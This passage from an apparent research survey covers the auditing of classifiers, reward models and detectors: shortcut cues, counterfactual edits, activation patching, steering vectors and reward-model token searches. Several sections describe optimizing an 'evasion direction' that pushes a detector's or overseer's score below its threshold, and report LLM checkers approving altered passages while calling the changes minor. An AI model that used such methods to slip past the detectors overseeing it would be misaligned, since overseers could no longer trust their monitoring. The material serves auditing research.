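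They then tried to build equally good triggers from word statistics. For each question type, they found the words most distinctive of text near correct answers, put random selections of those words around the wrong answer, and kept the best of twenty attempts. The table shows how often the BiDAF model selected the wrong answer.

| Question | Wrong answer alone | Surrounded by associated words | Surrounded by optimized words |
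|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

The optimized triggers include some words associated with answers. The trigger for "why" questions contains "because", the word most strongly associated with their answers. But it also contains "how", which never appears within four words before such an answer in the data.

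A better explanation came from a follow-up test, in which the team deleted everything in each question except the question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". The triggers then succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96.0% of the time for "why". With only that word to go on, the model chose the phrase that best fitted the type of question. This suggests that the triggers work largely by making a phrase look like a place, a date or a reason, which the team couldn't have established by reading the triggers alone.

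Part of each trigger seems to have worked only because of quirks in one network. Removing any word weakened the triggers on BiDAF but sometimes strengthened them on a different model. Shortening one "why" trigger raised its success rate on that model from 49.7% to 72.9%. An auditor trying to identify a cue could shorten a trigger by testing it on a second model and dropping the words that matter only to the first.

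### Naming a cue and editing it out

UNMASK, the method that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, starts with cues that people can already name. It has six stages:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of sentence pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any pair. On MNLI it produced 625.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each program matches its description, and GPT-4o repairs those that don't. After discarding failures and merging duplicates, 172 remained.
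3. The programs run on 5,000 labelled pairs. A pattern survives if its odds ratio with some label is at least 1.5 and statistically significant, both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.
4. A screening test looks at pairs where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong, and checks that the classifier still chooses that label unusually often. All ten patterns passed.
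5. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of real pairs while trying to preserve the relation between the sentences. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told the expected answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
6. A cue counts as verified if its removal lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p < 0.01.

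Because the cues are programs, they can describe relations between the two sentences, unlike fixed triggers or counts of single words. For example, one program tests whether more than half the words in the shorter sentence also appear in the longer one. The table shows six of the ten cues.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change in probability (points) | Verified on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
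| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both models |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both models |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both models |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both models |
| A word like "there" or "is" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
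| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

Word overlap, the cue that trigger words had not revealed, had the largest effects. It can affect many ordinary verdicts because 88.5% of entailment pairs share more than two words.

Negation had a much smaller effect in the controlled edits than in the trigger experiments. Adding "never" made Decomposable Attention label 95.90% of SNLI's entailment pairs as contradictions, whereas removing negation words from MNLI pairs lowered the probability of contradiction by an average of 7.9 points. The experiments used different models and data, but they also measured different things. Triggers show that a cue can override the rest of the text, while edits show how much the verdict depends on the cue where it occurs naturally, and real contradictions usually contain other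 evidence. A trigger's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much a cue matters in ordinary use.

### From a correlation in the data to use by a model

Correlation and use would match exactly under two conditions. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, assume that a classifier has learned the training distribution perfectly, and that within each class the cue is unrelated to the content that determines the label. Setting the cue to a value s then always shifts the classifier's log-odds for label 1 by

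λ(s) = log [P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)].

For a cue that is either present or absent, λ(present) − λ(absent) is the logarithm of the odds ratio, so removing the cue would divide the classifier's odds by that ratio. If the classifier gave contradiction a probability of 90%, removing a cue with an odds ratio of 2.86 would lower that probability to 76%, and removing one with an odds ratio of 10.01 would lower it to 47%.

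Ravuru and Srivastava measured a much smaller difference. The average falls for the two cues with those odds ratios were 7.9 and 7.4 points. One reason may be that negation isn't independent of the relevant content. A "never" in the hypothesis often makes it contradict the premise, so a classifier that already uses the sentence's meaning gains little by also counting the word. Rarity may matter too, because the cue with the odds ratio of 10.01 appeared in only 1% of contradiction pairs, which left a model few examples to learn it from.

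The finding that neither model used this cue rests on only 27 edited pairs left after deduplication. With so few, the test would have detected an effect of the observed size only about a third of the time. Ravuru and Srivastava consider the result consistent with the models not using the cue. But the average fall was about as large as for negation, which passed the test with 421 pairs, so it seems safer to leave open whether the models used this cue.

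There is better evidence that RoBERTa does not rely on some cues. In 78 pairs edited to test the cue that combines a word like "there" with "no" or "none", RoBERTa's output barely changed, while BERT's probability of contradiction fell significantly.

The film-review edits changed BERT's probabilities by only 0.3 and 0.7 points on average and revealed no reliance on any tested word pattern, although triggers made of sentiment words had flipped most of another classifier's verdicts. These results are compatible because replacing "terrible" with another expression of the same opinion leaves BERT plenty of evidence for a negative verdict, whereas a trigger adds evidence for the opposite one. The edits show that BERT doesn't depend on a particular list of words, but it may still use sentiment words. Ravuru and Srivastava tested only one trained copy of BERT on each dataset.

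They also applied UNMASK to classifiers that detect toxic online comments, where all ten cues passed. Editing out mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points. Removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered it by 67 points, but this isn't necessarily a fault, because insults are much of what makes a comment toxic.

The toxicity tests also show the problem with removing several cues together, as UNMASK does by default. With that method, removing interjections seemed to lower the probability of toxicity that BERT assigned by 24 points. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed only the interjections, the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.068).

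### How researchers generate and check counterfactual text

Researchers at first wrote counterfactual sentences by hand or filled in templates, which Ravuru and Srivastava describe as brittle. Two systems from 2021 automated the work. MiCE uses gradients to find the words that matter most to a classifier's verdict, masks them, and has a trained editing model fill the gaps to suit a different label. It searches for the smallest portion of the text that it can mask and refill to flip the verdict. Polyjuice, a fine-tuned GPT-2 language model, rewrites a sentence according to a code for the kind of change, such as negation or a different quantity. It does not use a classifier to choose its edits. Researchers can therefore use MiCE to find candidate cues and Polyjuice to test cues they have already named.

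Current language models can do both jobs from a written instruction, but an instruction to flip a verdict doesn't firmly limit what else they change. *iFlip* (2026) describes a method that gives a model feedback after each attempt. In one example, the hypothesis was about a man drawing in the dirt outside, and the target verdict was contradiction. Replacing "outside" with "outdoors" didn't change the verdict. The next attempt had the man cleaning a carpet indoors, which produced the target verdict. Further rounds added the original scene back alongside the carpet, and the verdict returned to neutral. The successful edit replaced nearly the whole sentence, so it gives little indication of which word or idea mattered.

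When a model is asked for a small edit that would change a decision, the edit often fails to change it. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models had to alter an input so that their own decision would change. On data about people's incomes, an average of 97% of the edits changed the decision when the models could alter as much as they liked, but only 36% did when the edit had to be minimal. Across all models and datasets, the models found the smallest edit that would work only 14.9% of the time. An auditor therefore has to run the classifier on every proposed edit, and can't assume that an edit described as minimal is the smallest that would work.

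Matton and colleagues define an ideal editor for testing a named cue as one that gives the cue a new value and leaves the content relevant to the label unchanged. One of their methods also requires that, apart from the cue, every edited version be equally likely under the training distribution. This fails if one value needs only a small substitution and another needs a longer or less fluent rewrite. For example, changing "she" to "he" in a biography is easy, but removing every sign of gender may mean rewriting several sentences, and a classifier might then respond to the awkward phrasing.

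*VoirDire* (2026), which concerns LLM judges, divides the effect of an imperfect rewrite into four parts:

observed change = intended effect + effect of altering what the judge should assess + effect of other stray changes + noise.

Averaging over many texts reduces noise, but not an error that most of the edits share. A placebo edit, which rewrites the same sentences to a similar extent but keeps the cue, can help estimate that error. Suppose removing the cue lowers a classifier's probability by 12 points and the placebo edit lowers it by 5. If the two rewrites have similar side effects, about 7 points are due to the cue. The comparison doesn't show whether removing the cue changed the correct label, so someone has to check that separately. Researchers have also developed ways to correct for imperfect rewrites when estimating what reward models favour.

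In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), a language model damaged the reasoning in some papers and, as a control, made edits to others that shouldn't affect their reasoning, so that researchers could compare an automatic reviewer's response to each. Annotators judged 88% of the edits to the research logic correct, but disagreed about 40% of the edits to conclusions. For instance, they weren't sure whether adding the word "significant" made a claim unsound.

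UNMASK has no placebo edit. Comparing models partly controls for this, because BERT and RoBERTa received the same edits, including any stray changes, and RoBERTa's output hardly changed for some cues. But RoBERTa may also be less sensitive to the stray changes.

It is easier to estimate how often the edits change the correct label. One person reviewed 100 edits that had passed UNMASK's automatic checks. Of these, 98 had removed the intended cue. The correct label stayed the same in 49 of 50 toxicity edits and 45 of 50 language-inference edits, counting borderline cases as failures.

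A 10% failure rate can matter when the measured effect is small. Suppose a classifier gives contradiction a probability of 90% before a faulty edit and correctly lowers it to 10% afterwards. If one edit in ten is like this, these edits alone lower the average by 8 points, which is about the whole effect measured for negation. The real distortion was probably smaller, since the five failures were subtle changes, such as softening "never" to "rarely". The 15-point fall for shared words would be much harder to explain this way.

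### How often rewrites change more than intended

Edits that passed UNMASK's checks were short and had survived a test for a specific label. Broader rewrites seem to introduce errors more often. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language researchers judged whether a model's rewrites of 282 scientific claims kept their meaning. They accepted 81.8% overall, and between 74.5% and 90.0% depending on the kind of rewriting. Their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the true rate is uncertain.

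Even a rewrite that follows its instruction can change several cues at once. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) gives an example in which a model made a text less formal. The share of adverbs rose from 4.3% to 14.2%, and the share of interjections rose from 0.1% to 7.4%. If this edit changed a classifier's verdict, an auditor couldn't tell whether the classifier relied on formality in general or on one of these word classes.

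Language models often have to check such edits, because people can't read thousands of them. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested four models as checkers. Each of 80 passages contained one deliberate change of meaning, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". In one condition nothing else changed, and in another a language model also reworded the surrounding text but copied the altered sentence exactly. The checkers saw the original passage beside the new one and should have rejected both versions. A third condition used the reworded passages but gave the checkers a short list of things to compare, including certainty, frequency and cause. The table shows how often they wrongly approved a passage.

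| Checker | Altered sentence only | Rest of the passage also reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |

The checkers sometimes noticed the change and approved it anyway. DeepSeek rejected a passage in which only "often" had become "always", then approved the reworded version and called the difference minor.

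The rewriting model had instructions to preserve every other claim, but a review arranged by Kaliutau found a possible further shift in meaning in 20 of 24 rewrites. The reworded passages may therefore have contained more errors than the planted one, yet the checkers approved them more often. These were deliberately difficult cases, so the approval rates don't show how often bad edits pass in practice. But they suggest that an auditor should keep edits short and tell the checker exactly what must stay the same.

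A checker with the list may also reject good rewrites. Kaliutau didn't include full paraphrases that preserved the meaning, so the experiment doesn't show how many it would reject. If it rejected many, an auditor would be left mainly with sentences that are easy to edit, and the measured effect of a cue might not hold for other sentences.

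## What does an optimized direction inside a network tell us?

Rewording a text to remove one cue usually changes others. An auditor with access to a model's internals can instead change the activations and leave the text alone. For a linear probe, optimizing a direction to flip the verdict only returns the probe's own weights. Reward models and fine-tuned detectors are less transparent, because a change at a middle layer passes through many further layers before it affects the score. Researchers hope that a direction optimized at such a layer will show where the model represents what it is judging. In the last three years, they have found several ways such a direction can flip the verdict without showing this.

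### Copying part of a network's state

At each layer, a language model computes a vector of numbers, its state, for every token of the text. Activation patching copies a state, or part of one, from a run on one input into a run on another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with an example about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component.
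2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activations with the stored ones.
3. See whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If copying a component's activations from one input to another changes the model's answer about where a landmark is, the component probably matters for recalling that location. The input that supplies the activations is the source, and the one that receives them is the base. Whole-state patching replaces the entire state at one place and involves no learning.

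To find out which part of a state matters, researchers patch along a single direction. Write h for the base state, Δ for the source state minus the base state, and d for a direction of length 1. The patched state is

h + (d · Δ) d.

This copies the difference between the two inputs along d and leaves the rest of the base state as it was.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction d by gradient descent. It keeps the model's weights fixed, patches many pairs of inputs, and adjusts d until the patched model gives the source input's answer. If that answer is an overseer's verdict, DAS is searching for an evasion direction. Researchers usually judge the result by how often or how much the answer changes, and many have taken a larger effect as better evidence that the model stores the concept along d.

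### A direction that works through an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues show with a three-unit network why this reading can fail. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The network copies its input to its output through the third unit. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so that h = (1, 0, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4). Patching along d = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) and gives the state (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input, although the third unit still holds the base value.

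The direction combines two units. The first is causally disconnected, meaning it differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it can affect the output but is 0 for every input. Patching along either one alone leaves the output at 1, but patching along their sum uses the difference in the first unit to switch on the second.

Makelov and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first, in a block of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They measured what share of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed:

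| What they patched | Share of the preference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole block | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% |

Copying the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer, but copying one direction within it removed nearly half of the preference for that answer. Most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that can't itself affect later layers. At least three-quarters of the block's dimensions are disconnected in this way, so an optimizer has many ways to combine them with dimensions that do affect later layers.

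Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and call the effects discoveries about how networks distribute information. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because directions that everyone accepts fail it. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the obvious right answer. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

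That figure depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. Rescaling the remainder to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, makes the output 5 again. The same happens with the supposedly illusory direction, because its remainder points the same way. So the test fails to separate the two directions in this network whether or not the remainder is rescaled, which supports the reply's conclusion more than its arithmetic.

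Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The learned direction changed the model's final answer in only 4.2% of cases, while their own searches on other tasks routinely did far better, reaching around 85% in one study. They would treat 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component that reliably removes half of a preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

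For an overseer, it matters a great deal whether the dormant part ever varies on real inputs. In the three-unit network it never does, so a direction that uses it shows how someone could manipulate the network but not what the network relies on. This is true whether one calls such a direction an illusion or a discovery.

### States outside the normal range

Patching can also create states that no input produces. For example, if a model's ordinary states fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of a state at the disc's right edge with the vertical coordinate of one at the top gives a state r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common kinds of intervention, including a version of DAS, and found that all three moved states away from their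 natural distribution.

They call the shift harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or sets up a change in behaviour that appears only in some contexts. The same shift can be harmless for one claim and pernicious for another.

One of their examples uses no optimization. A small network has three units that output zero when their input is negative, and it chooses class A if their outputs sum to more than zero. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero for all four states that occur naturally, two in each class. Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This flips the verdict to A, but only because the third unit now outputs 0.5. The same addition to the other class B state flips the verdict through an ordinary unit. Someone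 who only counted flips would record two successes and miss that one of them depended on a unit that is never active in natural states.

Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts by penalizing distance from natural states that had the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the intervention stayed as accurate as before when the penalty was small. They warn that hidden pathways may still activate when the shifts are smaller, and they had no general way to identify harmful shifts.

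In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models. They chose pathways that were not active on any test prompt, and could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When DAS was trained with the more conspicuous pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task ran mainly through them. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share was below 10% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in the largest model.

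Distance from natural states did not help identify these cases. On the pronoun task, successes that depended on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than other successes. A better test restricts later neurons to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. This test identified wrong-mechanism successes well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

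Planted pathways can't show how often such pathways arise naturally. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes by standard methods depended on neurons outside their usual range. The rate was higher only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to hold the real signal. About 30% of the remaining successes on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B then appeared to show such dependence. The true rates could be higher, because the same test detected no more than 2.6% of successes through planted pathways that kept every neuron in range. They could also be lower, because the test can overstate dependence when later layers compensate for the restricted neurons.

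### Why a part can move the answer more than the whole

Patching a learned direction often changes a network's answer more than patching the whole state, even though the direction is only part of that state. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, the median score of DAS, which learns such a direction, is two to three times that of whole-state patching. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) asked whether the extra effect comes from the network or from the method.

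Their analysis assumes that the answer changes in proportion to small changes in the state, which is what "to first order" means. Let w be the gradient of the answer with respect to the state, so that moving the state by v changes the answer by w · v. Then:

- whole-state patching has the effect w · Δ
- patching along d has the effect (w · d)(d · Δ).

If d₁, d₂ and so on are perpendicular directions that together span the whole space, their effects add up:

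Σ (w · dᵢ)(dᵢ · Δ) = w · Δ.

One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the other parts add up to a negative number. This can happen even if the other parts don't contain a competing concept. For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), and choose d halfway between them, at 22.5° to each.

| What is copied | Movement of the state | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
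| The part along d | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The rest | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The two inputs have the same second coordinate. The excess arises because copying only the part along d moves that coordinate by 0.354, and copying the rest would move it back.

If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between w and Δ has an effect of 0.5. The first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant, so this is the simplest form of the pathway in the three-unit network.

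When all pairs of inputs share one direction w, the largest effect that any single direction can have, divided by the effect of the whole state, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between w and the average Δ. The ratio is 1.21 at 45° and grows without limit as the angle approaches 90°. In the three-unit network the angle is about 72°, so an optimizer that simply wanted the largest output could move it from 1 to 9.3, well past the 5 that the source input produces. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° in the last state of real models on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, the best direction has 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

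### How the objective chooses the size of the effect

The training objective determines where the learned direction's effect falls within the range the network allows. An objective that always rewards a larger effect selects the largest one in that range. DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, which works in much the same way because it keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source's answer until that answer is almost certain. An objective with a target stops rewarding a larger effect once the target is reached.

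Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". A second review, the source, replaces "sweet" and "cherished" with a negative adjective and verb. They measure the log-odds of "terrible" over "great", and use T for the average change when the whole input is switched to the source. The last state before the output has 896 numbers. Copying all of them from the source run changes the log-odds by exactly T, because nothing else from the input can affect the output after that point. Copying only the component along the direction learned with cross-entropy changes the log-odds by 2.98 T.

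The pattern held across 14 models and a wide range of tasks. At the last state, DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction clearly could do so. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained from the same starting directions but minimized the squared difference between each pair's effect and its total effect. The resulting effects differed from T by a median of only 3.0%.

At least for number agreement, whole-state patching does not seem to score low because it also copies another feature that counteracts the first. The benchmark's pairs changed the noun as well as whether it was singular or plural. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, the excess was about the same, and changing only the noun had no effect on average.

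Earlier in the network, each place carries only some of the information, so patching the whole state there has an effect, G, that is often far below T. At the verb "cherished" in layer 10, copying the whole state moved the answer by 0.09 T, while copying only the learned direction moved it by 0.86 T. Most of the excess came from attention, which lets a later token draw on earlier ones. The learned direction made the last word attend more to the verb. When the researchers held attention at its original values, 89% of the direction's effect disappeared.

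DAS exceeded whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 such places in six small models. Using T as the target for the squared error didn't fix this, because T was too high for a single place. Using G instead brought the learned effect close to G. The excess also occurs without training. The average gradient and the difference between the class averages each had slightly less effect than the whole state, but a direction halfway between them had more than twice as much.

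### Checking a learned effect against the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a three-step check for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, either alone or together with one other part of the text at the same layer, whichever shows the larger contribution.
2. Divide the learned effect by that figure. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
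3. If whole-state patching has no clear effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses that place.

In every case, they also repeat the learned patch with attention held fixed. For the film review, the check gives these results, in multiples of T:

| Place | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | Learned effect lost when attention is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
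| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | none | 88% |
| Last state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The adjective passes the whole-state patching test. The verb at layer 10 carries some information, but far less than DAS suggests. The word "I" is the same in both reviews, and whole-state patching gives no sign that the network uses the state at that word here.

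A ratio near 1 doesn't show that a direction is faithful to the model's computation. The dormant combination in the three-unit network moves the output exactly as far as the whole state does, so the check would miss it. A faithful direction can also have a ratio above 1. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found another direction that removed 140.7% of the model's preference, compared with 123.6% for the whole state, and further experiments convinced them that it was faithful.

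Some published findings also held up under the check. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt one of CausalGym's maps, they found the same path through the network that CausalGym had reported. The ranking of methods changed, however, because the lead of DAS over whole-state patching was almost entirely excess.

The theory is less accurate inside the network, where learned effects exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 places, mostly through attention. The check doesn't depend on the theory, because it compares two measured effects, but it can miss information that the network carries through three or more parts of the text together. The tests covered only base models, and most tests inside the network used small ones.

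### When steering vectors fail

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vector is often the difference between the model's average activations on texts that show a trait and on texts that don't, scaled to a strength the user chooses. Recent experiments give several reasons to be cautious about concluding that a vector represents formality because adding it makes the text more formal.

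Steering often fails. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts and a range of strengths. Overall, steering succeeded 11% to 23% of the time, depending on the model and method. Steering too weakly left the concept out, and steering too strongly made the response incoherent. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts, so a failure at one strength is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. Surface features such as emojis were harder to steer than tone or topic. This is a problem for auditors, because many suspected shortcuts are surface features.

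Some of these failures are predictable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared 36 behaviours in one model. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the two groups of examples well. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also finds that separation predicts success, but leaves open whether the model uses that separation. A vector can suit a concept on average and still be wrong for a given prompt. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the most common failure involved prompts whose activations pointed against the steering direction, which accounted for 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the task family.

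Different vectors can steer a model in the same way, so successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that adding any component that has no effect on later layers gives a different vector with the same effect, at least for small changes. In their experiments on five traits in two models, adding a random perpendicular vector made a negligible difference on average. Vectors from two extraction methods also had similar effects, even when they pointed in partly opposite directions. The experiments are weaker evidence than the mathematical argument, because two vectors that barely change the text would also look equivalent.

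An auditor testing an optimized direction needs to compare it with vectors of the same size that were built in the same way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a test of vectors meant to make a model perform a particular task. These vectors were much larger than natural changes in the activations, so the test compared them with others of the same length. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalized scale, and none of the four alternatives exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended vector scored 0.54, while three vectors built for comparison scored between 0.61 and 0.67 and a random one scored 0.18. With only the random control, the Qwen vector would have looked specific to its task.

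### Comparing an evasion direction with a natural pass

None of these experiments tested an overseer, so what follows is an inference from them. Training a direction to lower a detector's score as far as possible is the kind of optimization that inflates effects. The natural comparison is to patch in the whole state from a document that the detector passes without intervention.

Suppose a flagged document scores 3 in log-odds, a similar document that passes scores −1, and the threshold is 0. Copying the passing document's whole last state into the flagged document's run lowers the score by 4. If copying only the part along the learned direction lowers it by 10, that is 6 points more than the difference between the two documents' scores. At an earlier layer, copying the whole state might lower the score by 0.2, while copying only the part along the learned direction lowers it by 3. That would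 suggest a route through the detector that this pair of documents doesn't normally activate.

The comparison is fair only if the auditor copies the natural difference between the two documents along the direction. Many searches instead add a vector of arbitrary length, and the result that parts sum to the whole doesn't cover this. Whole-state patching transfers every difference between the two texts, so it is best to use a passing document that differs from the flagged one mainly in the suspected cue. Patching from a second flagged document would show how much the score moves between different texts with the same verdict.

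A single direction is especially hard to identify in an overseer, because a reward model or detector has only one score, while a language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary. If the overseer's state has 4,096 dimensions, then to first order, an optimizer can add any mixture of 4,095 independent directions to a successful change without affecting the score.

When a linear probe reads the patched state directly, patching along the probe's own weights has exactly the same effect on its output as copying the whole state. The check therefore gives a ratio of 1 whatever the probe has learned, whether it tracks deception or the length of the prompt.

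## What have searches found in reward models?

A search through a network's activations can end at a state that no text produces. Most searches of reward models avoid this by searching over responses, so they always return text the model could score. If the response is a single word, researchers can try every word and be sure they have found the highest score. They can test only some of the possible longer responses, and the results are harder to interpret because many features change at once. A method from 2026 searches over short descriptions of features and tests each description on many responses.

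### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked ten open reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The vocabularies include word fragments, emoji and pieces of code, and have about 256,000 tokens in the models built on Google's Gemma 2 and about 128,000 in those built on Meta's Llama 3. Nine of the models were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and the tenth was the leading model with 2 billion parameters.

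The table shows tokens from the two ends of the ranking for two models from the same developer.

| | Gemma-based model | Llama-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity" (4.47), "sonder" (4.22) | "freedom" (3.36), "LOVE" (3.25), "LIFE" (3.20) |
| Among the lowest | "murderers" (−9.50), "Hitler" (−9.56), slurs (down to −9.63) | "jihadists" (−11.06), "homosexuals" (−11.31), the code fragment ".assertFalse" (−11.43) |

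"Sonder" is a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Gemma-based model also scored "blacks" near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups are overrepresented in the unsafe or rejected training examples, but developers document their data too poorly for outsiders to trace such effects confidently.

The team compared the models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of topics from Wikipedia. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among more than 7,000 topics for the website's visitors and 6,591st on average for the reward models. The visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models weren't given. The reward models also differed from one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.55 between two models, compared with 0.29 between a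 model and the visitors. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach". A preference found in one reward model may therefore be absent from another with a similar leaderboard rank.

A high score doesn't always reflect the question, either. When the team asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever, some answers scored well on both prompts, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For the "best" prompt, this was true of all ten models, but of only two after the team controlled for how positive each word was. For the "worst" prompt, it was true of seven models before that adjustment and eight after it.

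An exhaustive search can't miss a higher-scoring token, but it covers only one-token answers to a question few users ask. For longer answers, the team used a gradient-guided search that swaps one token at a time. On the Gemma-based model in the table, strings of two or three tokens combining "LIFE" or "LOVE" with Markdown asterisks scored above 9, about twice as much as the best single token. The search doesn't show how much of the increase came from the asterisks. When the team dropped "in one word" from the question and searched for a longer answer, the result scored 9.68 and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The positive words, broken grammar and stray formatting in these answers could each be contributing to the scores.

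### Values inherited from pretraining

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was part of a wider pattern. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with 54 versions of the question, half asking for something good and half for something bad. They used psychologists' lists of words about agency, such as "success" and "ability", and about communion, such as "love" and "friends". For the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, even the Llama-based models' top ten tokens included more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33), while the Gemma-based models' top ten had five communion words and no agency words.

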